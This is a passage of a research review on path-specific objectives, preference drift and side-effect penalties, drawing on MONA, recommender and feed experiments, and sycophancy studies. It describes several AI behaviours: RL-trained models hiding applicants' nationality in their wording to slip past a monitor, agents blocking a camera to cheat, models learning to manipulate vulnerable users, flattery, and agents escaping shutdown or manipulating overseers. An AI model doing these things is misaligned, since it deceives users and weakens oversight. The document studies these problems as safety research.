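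The agent's honesty depends on how the game assigns that point. If a weak signaller got its 1 point for defending, the path-specific agent would always defend, and the other player would mistake weak signallers for strong ones as often as before. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, this would still not count as deception, because the agent would not intend to affect the other player's decision.

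Their other game shows a drawback of blocking. The signaller knows a number that the other player has to guess, and it usually earns a reward when the guess is right. Occasionally it earns more if the other player guesses a particular wrong number. An honest signaller would report the true number every time. But every reward depends on the other player's guess, so blocking the path through that guess leaves the agent with nothing to learn from, and its signals carry no information. With shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and accepts it only if it passes, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. That check was feasible because the games were small enough to test every possible situation. Sahbane and colleagues held the other player's strategy fixed, so the experiments measure whether the signaller deceives but not whether its behaviour changes the other player's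 dispositions over time.

### Training larger models

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) had already measured the effect of blocking a path in more complex systems. Its method asks for feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes, so that the agent's action cannot corrupt the feedback on itself. The experiments compared how often different agents tampered. One of the alternatives tested was an ordinary agent with a penalty from a neural network trained to recognise tampering. Farquhar and colleagues later classed decoupled approval, among other proposals, as a special case of their own method.

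*MONA* (2025), also with Farquhar as first author, extended this kind of test to language models, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The method rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, so an early step can't earn reward through its effect on later ones.

In one experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model could therefore score higher by hiding the nationality in its text.

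The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning used the applicant's nationality while almost never triggering the monitor. It scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. The team confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the model's score fall sharply. Its summary for a Welsh applicant described the application favourably, while its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant raised doubts about the same facts. The model trained with MONA was almost unaffected by the change and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

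This comes close to measuring stability. The team blocked the incentive to pass on nationality, then checked whether the model still passed it on by accident. It hardly did, but they tested only one model and one kind of text. They also found that the model's existing habits mattered. In one run they mistakenly rewarded it for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its wording. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

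They also deliberately reopened the path. They had a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer to predict whether the summary would be useful. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, even though they still trained each step separately. Approval that depends on real outcomes can therefore let the blocked effect influence the reward again.

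The third *MONA* environment is a grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game after one box, but an agent can score twice by blocking the camera's view. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed results that the *MONA* team had released for this task, so the analysis is not an independent replication. The ordinary agent cheated by blocking the camera 91.5 per cent of the time, and the MONA agent never did.

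Heath also ran small new experiments that replaced the ideal overseer with one learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for MONA with the ideal overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The same problem arises with preference drift, because a recommender that has learned nothing also changes its users less. Any measure of the blocked variable therefore needs to be reported with a measure of competence, as in Krueger and colleagues' plot of drift against accuracy.

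None of these tests shows whether removing an agent's incentive to manipulate people would protect their preferences, because a camera is more like the puzzle box than like a preference. It stays unblocked unless an agent moves a box in front of it, and the intended way to do the task gives the agent no reason to. In the recommender simulation, however, doing the task well changes the user. MONA also can't prevent undesirable behaviour that earns its reward in a single step, such as the paper's example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe.

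Heath considers content recommendation a promising place to try MONA, and thinks the hard part would be finding an approval signal that captures real value to the user instead of engagement. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tried MONA there, or to have repeated Farquhar and colleagues' test of preference drift on a modern language model.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built environments that might suit a test of blocking the path through the user. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Williams and Carroll discuss further safety training and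 using a second language model to filter out bad responses during training, but neither remedy blocks the path through the user.

A path-specific version would base the model's reward on the rating each user would have given in their state of mind before the conversation. The experimenters could then measure separately how often the model still manipulated people and how far users' views had moved by the end. They would need to compare equally helpful models and run the test under several assumptions about how easily the simulated users change their minds.

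## Evidence from people and deployed systems

The simulated users came to like whatever they saw because the researchers programmed them to. Measuring how easily real people's preferences change requires experiments on people. Farquhar and colleagues call the case for stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree", and they think political preferences might be fairly stable because such preferences already withstand competing pressures.

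If the system in an experiment could not have gained from changing people, any change it caused was side-effect influence. If it could have gained, the change may have been either manipulation or side-effect influence, and measuring people's opinions before and after can't distinguish the two. Evidence from commercial platforms' ranking algorithms is mostly ambiguous in this way, because the algorithms pick posts by predicted engagement, which can depend on users' opinions.

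Side effects are likely to be harmful if people change easily and if a system with no incentive to change them often does the things that change them. When researchers choose what the system shows, even a clear result measures only how people respond. Researchers still have to guess how often an ordinary system would show the same thing.

### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

Email programs and word processors now often suggest the next few words as a person types. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether such suggestions can change the writer's mind. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

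In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before they began. On a five-point scale, the people who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the unaided writers. The shift appeared even among the 30 per cent or so who accepted none of the suggested words, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than the list.

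In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who received suggestions again moved towards the model's side, while those of the control group did not change. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

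The set-up did not reward the assistant for what people believed at the end, so the change in their views counts as side-effect influence. But the researchers chose which way the assistant leaned, and an ordinary assistant would not push so consistently. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of a similar writing tool, describes an openly opinionated assistant as an analytic extreme. It also points out that supposedly neutral models have systematic political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to offer. The half-point shift therefore probably overstates the effect of everyday autocomplete on one writer in one sitting, though that effect is unlikely to be zero.

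Other experiments with fixed systems found similar effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers showed 2,004 people mock search results with no AI summary, or with one at the top or in the middle of the page. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its stance, and summaries at the top changed attitudes more than those in the middle. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who talked with a politically biased model changed their opinions, and how they divided a budget, to match its bias, whichever party they had supported before.

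People also defer to machines on non-political questions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. The researchers conclude that working with the AI, which was biased, made people's own judgements more biased.

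All of these experiments remove the competing pressures that Farquhar and colleagues rely on. Participants encounter one influence and usually answer the survey minutes later. A half-point effect under those conditions is compatible with a much smaller one in ordinary life, where friends and newspapers counteract it. That possibility would be less reassuring if millions of people wrote with the same assistant, because the influences would no longer come from many directions. Naaman makes a similar point about elections, where a shift of some 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result.

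### Changing what a feed shows

Researchers can run experiments on social media feeds while people go about their ordinary lives, subject to all the usual influences. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tests whether hostile political posts cause affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. The researchers wrote a browser extension that reorders posts on X, formerly Twitter, as the page loads. A language model marked political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence.

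During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the remaining week, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, about 11 a day. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those shown fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their own control group, and those shown more ended 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates had wide margins of error, with the first ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

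Piccardi and colleagues designed the change to affect people's feelings, but the software that carried it out gained nothing. Neither treatment had a measurable effect on how often people visited, shared or liked. Over the one week of the study, making users more hostile therefore brought the platform no detectable benefit, which left little basis for an instrumental control incentive. The study was too small to exclude a slight benefit.

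Hostile political posts still made up 10.6 per cent of the posts users viewed before the experiment. About 32 per cent of the posts were political, and a third of those were hostile. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. A recommender that ignored every effect on users' feelings would therefore still favour political posts, because users already engage with them, and some of those posts would be hostile. This resembles the example of the invented user whose existing tastes led a path-blocked recommender to show them political posts.

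*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. Its extension altered Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election, and the analysis covered 9,386 people. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ). The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

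The study found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. The effect on polarisation was significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which is fairly weak evidence in a study with ten main outcomes, although the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction.

Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation. The fifth, *Add News*, was designed to teach people about current affairs. It inserted posts on topics each user followed, drawn from 95 credible news sources of varied political leaning, until news made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed. Its 1,444 users did not become measurably better informed, but their polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest reduction of the five.

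*Add News* is the closest thing here to a field test of side-effect influence. Its ranking matched posts to topics and ignored how users felt about the parties, so it had no incentive to change those feelings. It missed its own target but changed them anyway. Its designers had some reason to expect this, since an earlier experiment had asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side and found a similar reduction.

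Most people would call this side effect an improvement, so it isn't evidence of harm. But it does show that a change can slightly affect people's feelings about political parties without being designed to. Stray and colleagues note that news people already agree with can increase polarisation, so a news feature that matched users' opinions as well as their interests might have had the opposite effect, also unintentionally.

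### Switching a platform's own algorithm on and off

Neither of those experiments tested the rankings that the companies use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) were able to test X's ranking without the company's help because X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

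Among people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. A shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and took a more favourable view of Russia's position on the war in Ukraine. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Neither party identification nor affective polarisation changed.

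Here the system could have gained from changing users' opinions. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, against 2,800 in the chronological feed, and people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who did not. If conservative users engage more, an algorithm that learns from engagement might come to shift people that way. It might equally show conservative posts because users already engage with them, and change opinions as a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, so decisions inside the company are a third possible explanation. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and no experiment on users alone could. That would require comparing what the algorithm shows with what it would show if it scored posts for users whose opinions had stayed the same.

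People who already used the algorithm and switched to the chronological feed did not move back. This half of the experiment had about 3,760 people, compared with about 1,200 in the other, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result. The estimated change was 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.045 either way, so a full reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely.

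Before the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed them less from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. This doesn't show that political views are stable, because the result would be the same if the algorithm had never changed anybody's views or if it had changed them years before and the change had lasted. The first possibility would support the case for path-specific objectives, and the second would be close to the worst outcome for it.

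*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives further reasons why such experiments may find no effect. A platform's recommendations may already have shaped the set of people a user follows, and a few weeks with a different feed does not undo that. A chronological feed can also contain posts that other users found through the algorithm and shared.

Gauthier and colleagues found some support for this explanation in their own data. People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative political activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who never switched, an increase of 60 per cent. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of account people followed. Only 24 per cent of users had chosen the chronological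 feed, and they were older and better educated than the rest, so the two groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured. The result held when the data were reweighted to match the groups on such traits.

Follow lists would be a problem for a designer who wanted to use a path-specific objective. If the designer treated opinions as delicate and follow lists as an ordinary part of the world, much as Farquhar and colleagues treated users' loyalty, the algorithm would still gain whenever somebody followed an account that produces popular posts, so it would encourage them to. The new accounts could then change the person's opinions for as long as the person followed them, without lowering the algorithm's score.

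Other studies of engagement ranking have the same ambiguity. Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared posts that Twitter's ranking chose with posts from a chronological feed. The chosen posts made readers feel worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations and slightly better about their own. These were reactions to particular posts and may not last. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings that were personalised and also rewarded engagement polarised an audience. In both studies the ranking could benefit from the changes it caused in readers, so neither shows how much of the effect would remain if it could not.

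### Assistants that flatter

People increasingly take personal problems to chatbots. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophancy affects people's views of their own quarrels.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges had found the narrator at fault, and imagined themselves as the narrator. They then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the judges. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do or to avoid endorsing them.

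| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.07 points higher with flattery | 1.03 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.34 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9 per cent higher | 9 per cent higher |

The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI. They were smaller for people's own conflicts, which are the more realistic test, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one conversation. The effect may have been larger because Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for fairly low-stakes conflicts in which it was unclear who was right, which left opinions room to move. They also compared flattery with an assistant that held back or disagreed, and some of the difference may come from people whom that assistant made less sure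 of themselves. The flattering chatbot seldom mentioned the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, so it could have changed people's minds partly by leaving things out, without arguing for anything.

The chatbot in the experiment had no incentive to influence participants, because it did not learn from them. Its influence was a side effect of how the researchers had set it up. Deployed assistants are different, because companies train them partly on what users like. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

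Training on users' ratings could favour flattery in two ways. People may enjoy hearing that they were right, or the conversation may persuade them that they were right and so make them think better of the assistant. A path-specific reward would remove only the incentive to persuade. If people mostly want validation from the outset, an assistant trained on that reward would still flatter them, and they would still come away surer of themselves.

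Cheng and colleagues measured ratings and beliefs after the same conversation, so their results can't show how much each motive contributes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, offers some evidence from three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants stated their views on subjects such as gun control, then talked to a chatbot that was told to validate them, told to challenge them or given no special instructions. The researchers concluded that people's preference for flattering chatbots risks making their attitudes more extreme and increasing their overconfidence. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the validation itself. If so, blocking the path through the user's beliefs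 may do little to reduce flattery.

A single conversation is also weak evidence about months of use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks, randomly assigned to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems, each 7 to 20 turns long. The main result, stated in the title, concerns how people experience each other's company rather than their opinions.

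The neutral group provides a useful comparison with an assistant that neither flatters nor argues. Comparisons with people who had no chatbot are less reliable, because nearly 16 per cent of people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10 per cent of those without one.

### What ordinary use can and cannot show

Finding out how common this is requires looking at the systems people actually use, because experiments with paid volunteers do not show it. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 widely available models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they had. On average, the models told the person they were not at fault 51 per cent of the time. On a separate set of 6,560 statements about possibly harmful behaviour, such as deceiving somebody, the models endorsed the behaviour in 47 per cent of the answers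 that took a clear position. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that, overall, models affirm users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do.

These models were current in 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them. The figures still suggest that the flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was ordinary behaviour for models that year, whereas researchers exaggerated the slant in the autocomplete for their experiment.

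OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the new version was too flattering. A company can therefore release a more flattering assistant than it wants to and then reverse the change, but the episode does not show whether anybody's beliefs changed in the meantime, or whether they changed back after the withdrawal.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched records of real assistant use for signs that a conversation might distort the user's picture of reality. The most common route was flattery, in which the assistant emphatically confirmed what the user already believed. The next was false precision, in which it gave exact answers to questions nobody can answer exactly. Inventing false information was less common. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, which fits Cheng and colleagues' choice of personal quarrels for their tests.

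In most of the groups of conversations examined, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on, and users typically sought the confirmation and built on it. That pattern has at least two explanations. The assistant may have strengthened a belief that would otherwise have faded, or people whose belief was already growing may have talked about it at length and would have reached the same belief without the assistant. A record of the conversation would look the same in both cases because it doesn't show what the person would have believed without the assistant.

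Records can therefore show how many people receive a kind of response, which subjects it concerns and how conversations develop. They cannot show whether the response changed people, or whether the assistant learned to give it because changing earlier users was rewarded or because those users already liked it. A company could find out whether the response changes people by giving a random group of users a less flattering assistant and surveying both groups a few weeks later. Finding out why the assistant gives the response would also require changing its training.

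### Which preferences hold

The best support for Farquhar and colleagues' guess is that party identity held steady in the experiments that measured it. Seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change it, and researchers found no change in the Meta experiments either. Warmth towards the other party changes by only a degree or two out of 100, even when researchers choose posts to change it. Bad moods seem to pass quickly. Piccardi and colleagues found that users felt about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale while reading a feed with more hostile posts. A survey the day after the experiment ended showed no significant difference, but it asked about the previous week and used a coarser scale.

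Opinions on particular issues look much less stable. They shifted after seven weeks on X and after a single essay. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* also suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than deep political identities, which may take far longer to change than the several weeks of an experiment. People's judgements of their own conduct shifted most, in one conversation with an assistant that was unusual only in agreeing with them.

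So "political beliefs" is too broad a category for a designer to call stable or unstable, since a recommender could change what people think about a war without changing their party loyalty. People's judgements about a friend or partner face fewer competing pressures than their politics, because often nobody else hears the story. By Farquhar and colleagues' reasoning, we should least expect these judgements to be stable.

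The feed experiments disagree less about affective polarisation than they seem to. Stray and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect, while Gauthier and colleagues found no clear one. But Gauthier and colleagues' reported p-value implies a margin of error of between 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations around zero for people who switched the algorithm on, so their experiment could have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. The treatments also differed. Stray's and Piccardi's teams chose posts for their tone or political content, whereas Gauthier's team compared two feeds that both contained a good deal of politics.

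A more serious disagreement is that laboratory experiments find large changes within minutes, while field experiments find small ones over weeks or months. The changes may fade, or they may be smaller when people are exposed to other influences. The field experiments may also have started too late, after the platforms had already changed the participants. The measurements were not timed in a way that can distinguish these explanations.

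| Experiment | Time exposed | Last measurement | Could the system gain from the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted autocomplete, as described by Dolan | One essay | Straight afterwards | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflicts | One conversation | Straight afterwards | Not in the experiment |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Seven days | The day after | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About seven weeks | While still on the assigned feed | Yes |
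| Stray and colleagues, *Add News* | Several months | While still using the extension | No |

None of the five studies followed people for more than a day after the exposure ended. The only evidence of lasting change is indirect. It comes from X users whose opinions did not shift when they left the algorithmic feed, and in that experiment the system could have gained from influencing them. Nobody has yet shown that the change lasts when the influence is purely a side effect.

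## Adding protection, and what it costs

Without waiting for studies that follow users for years, designers who doubt that people's preferences are stable can train an agent so that changing people lowers its score. The agent then has an incentive to keep people's preferences close to whatever baseline the designers chose.

### A penalty for changing someone's preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it, then compare the prediction with changes it has some reason to trust, called "safe shifts".

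Their model represents each post and each user's preferences as vectors, and the user's engagement with a post is the product of the two. The distance between the changes that a recommender $\pi$ causes and a safe shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the post that the user picks at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what those preferences would have been after the safe shift. The distance is large when people like what they pick but would not have liked it without the recommender's influence.

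Suppose a site offers someone a gardening post and a gossip post every day, which the person originally values at 0.8 and 0.3. The recommender then changes the person's preferences so that they choose gossip. A path-specific objective scores the offer as if the unchanged person were choosing, so the score is 0.8 whether or not the person has changed. Carroll and colleagues let the real person choose and then value the choice by the original preferences, so the change lowers the recommender's score to 0.3.

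They use two safe shifts. One is no shift at all, which they call very crude, because people change without any interference and nobody wants a system that tries to keep them the same. The other is the change that would happen if a recommender showed the user posts at random. Their training objective adds up three versions of engagement at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

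The first term values the user's choices by their current preferences, the second by their initial ones, and the third by those they would have developed with the random recommender. The experiments give all three terms equal weight, which is equivalent, up to scale, to subtracting a third of each distance from ordinary engagement.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. The users chose more predictably in some regions of taste than in others, and their tastes drifted towards those they expected the site to satisfy. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove their tastes into a single region. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

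| Average total per simulated user | Long-term | Myopic | Long-term, penalised | Myopic, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| Value by preferences after random posts | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 | 3.10 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 | 12.90 |

Users of the unpenalised long-term recommender were picking posts that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The penalty raised that value to 6.21. It also cut engagement by 30 per cent, which seems more than the "slight expense" the paper describes, although engagement was only 7.5 per cent lower than with the myopic recommender. The sums in the bottom row are weaker evidence because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise them.

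A real company cannot see its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from records of which posts users saw and which they picked. They then trained recommenders on users simulated by that network. When tested on the original simulated users, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was too high, at 7.17, but its estimates still ranked the two correctly. The method requires assuming in advance how preferences turn into choices, and the experiment included no real users.

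The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In the simulation, random posts also moved users' tastes, but in the opposite direction from the long-term recommender. The objective treats that movement as safe, so a user whose tastes would otherwise have stayed the same may count as having moved away from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

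The penalty also gives the recommender a reason to oppose changes that users welcome. If a friend gets a gardener interested in sailing, every sailing post the gardener picks has a low value by their initial preferences. A recommender with a fixed baseline shows few sailing posts whether it is indifferent or penalised, but only the penalised one gains if the person loses interest in sailing and goes back to gardening.

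### Penalties on side effects in general

Other researchers have looked for penalties that do not require designers to list what the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box can never put flowers in that vase. So they pay the agent, on top of its reward for the present task, an amount proportional to

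$$\sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right],$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to finish it from the present state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. An impossible task contributes nothing.

This reward creates a problem when something other than the agent changes the world. If somebody is eating, every future task involving the food will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a task that the agent could finish three steps after grabbing the food, grabbing it is worth 0.73 on that task, compared with 0 for leaving it.

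"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" removes the incentive to interfere by comparing the agent with a copy that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent is rewarded for a future task only to the extent that the copy could also have done it. The copy would have let the person finish eating, so the agent gets no reward for the food tasks whether or not it takes the food. The paper proves that this removes the interference incentive in environments without randomness. In small grid worlds, this version avoided both side effects and interference.

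Someone growing out of a hobby is in much the same position as the food. If one possible future task is to get the person to click on posts about that hobby, the agent has a reason to keep them interested in it. Comparing with the default policy removes that reason, provided the designers' model predicts that the person would have lost interest anyway. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default policy to others.

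Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is called attainable utility preservation, and its extra goals can be random. In one set of grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid harms such as bumping into a person pacing back and forth, five random goals were enough to make it careful. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

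The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids a shutdown becomes better able to achieve every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping correction.

In a recommender, this kind of penalty would catch some influence on people. Hardening a user's political views makes it easier to win clicks with political posts and harder to win them with anything else, and both changes would count. But the penalty measures what the agent can do, not what the person can do or would want. A post that made someone lonelier without affecting any of the extra goals would incur no penalty, while a good maths lesson could incur a large one because it changes what the pupil will respond to.

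The two papers also disagree about the baseline. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. They reject a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted, because a robot could then rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and throw the vase away to match that world. Krakovna and colleagues reply with the example of a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under Turner and colleagues' comparison, the robot has no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase will also break if the robot does nothing.

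Both problems carry over to people. Under a comparison with a world without the agent, a tutoring program rewarded for a pupil's exam result could gain by making the pupil forget the lesson after the exam. Under a step-by-step comparison, a recommender that has hardened somebody's opinions has no incentive to help undo the damage. It treats the hardened opinions as normal, much like the recommender that restarted its baseline before every post.

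*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the agent's abilities with any scoring function the designers choose, and adjusts the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, while the system runs, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Designers would then not have to guess $\lambda$, but only if someone can recognise a bad outcome when it happens. That is easy with a broken vase, but path-specific objectives were meant to avoid having to judge whether a change in someone's opinions is bad.

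### A constraint in place of a price

With any penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the harm. Carey and Everitt rule that out for one particular harm, the loss of an overseer's vigilance. Their constrained optimisation algorithm picks the policy with the highest expected reward $R$ among those that satisfy three conditions:

$$P^{\pi}(C=0) = 1, \qquad P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

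The condition $C=0$ means that the human is vigilant, and the other two conditions are obedience and caution, as defined earlier. If any policy meets all three, the algorithm returns one that does. The proof is immediate because these constraints define the algorithm's required output. In the small model where both kinds of indifferent agent manipulated their overseer, the constraints exclude manipulation no matter how much extra conversation it would bring.

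The constraint is hard to check because vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility. A human is vigilant, for example, if they ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse *for them*. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who had that utility function could build an agent to maximise it, and instructions would then be unnecessary or at least much less useful. Instructions are meant to correct an agent whose designers got its goals wrong.

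The constraint would be of some use even to a designer who knew the human's utility, because an agent can serve people's present interests in a way that leaves them unable to change its course later. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user changes and simply wants to be obeyed, the chatbot gives them an expected utility of −1, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

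Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar argument about AI systems whose goal is human welfare. Such a system cannot gain by getting rid of people, but it may gain by manipulating the few who can overrule it. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare and there are 50 overseers among 50 million people, damage to the overseers' judgement counts for a millionth as much as the same damage to everyone's. The argument applies to a system that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected, and to theories of welfare in which the damage harms only the overseers. Clark also describes path-specific objectives as an engineered way of valuing people's informed judgement. That seems too generous, because such an objective removes a reason to damage that judgement but gives no reason to preserve it.

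Carey and Everitt list some partial substitutes for knowing the human's utility. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, or designers could train the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods could remove the incentive to lie, and tools that examine a model's internal workings might detect lies. Carey and Everitt also suggest using the two impact penalties above to get something like caution. They expect some existing methods to fall short, since the paper's guarantee requires vigilance with probability one.

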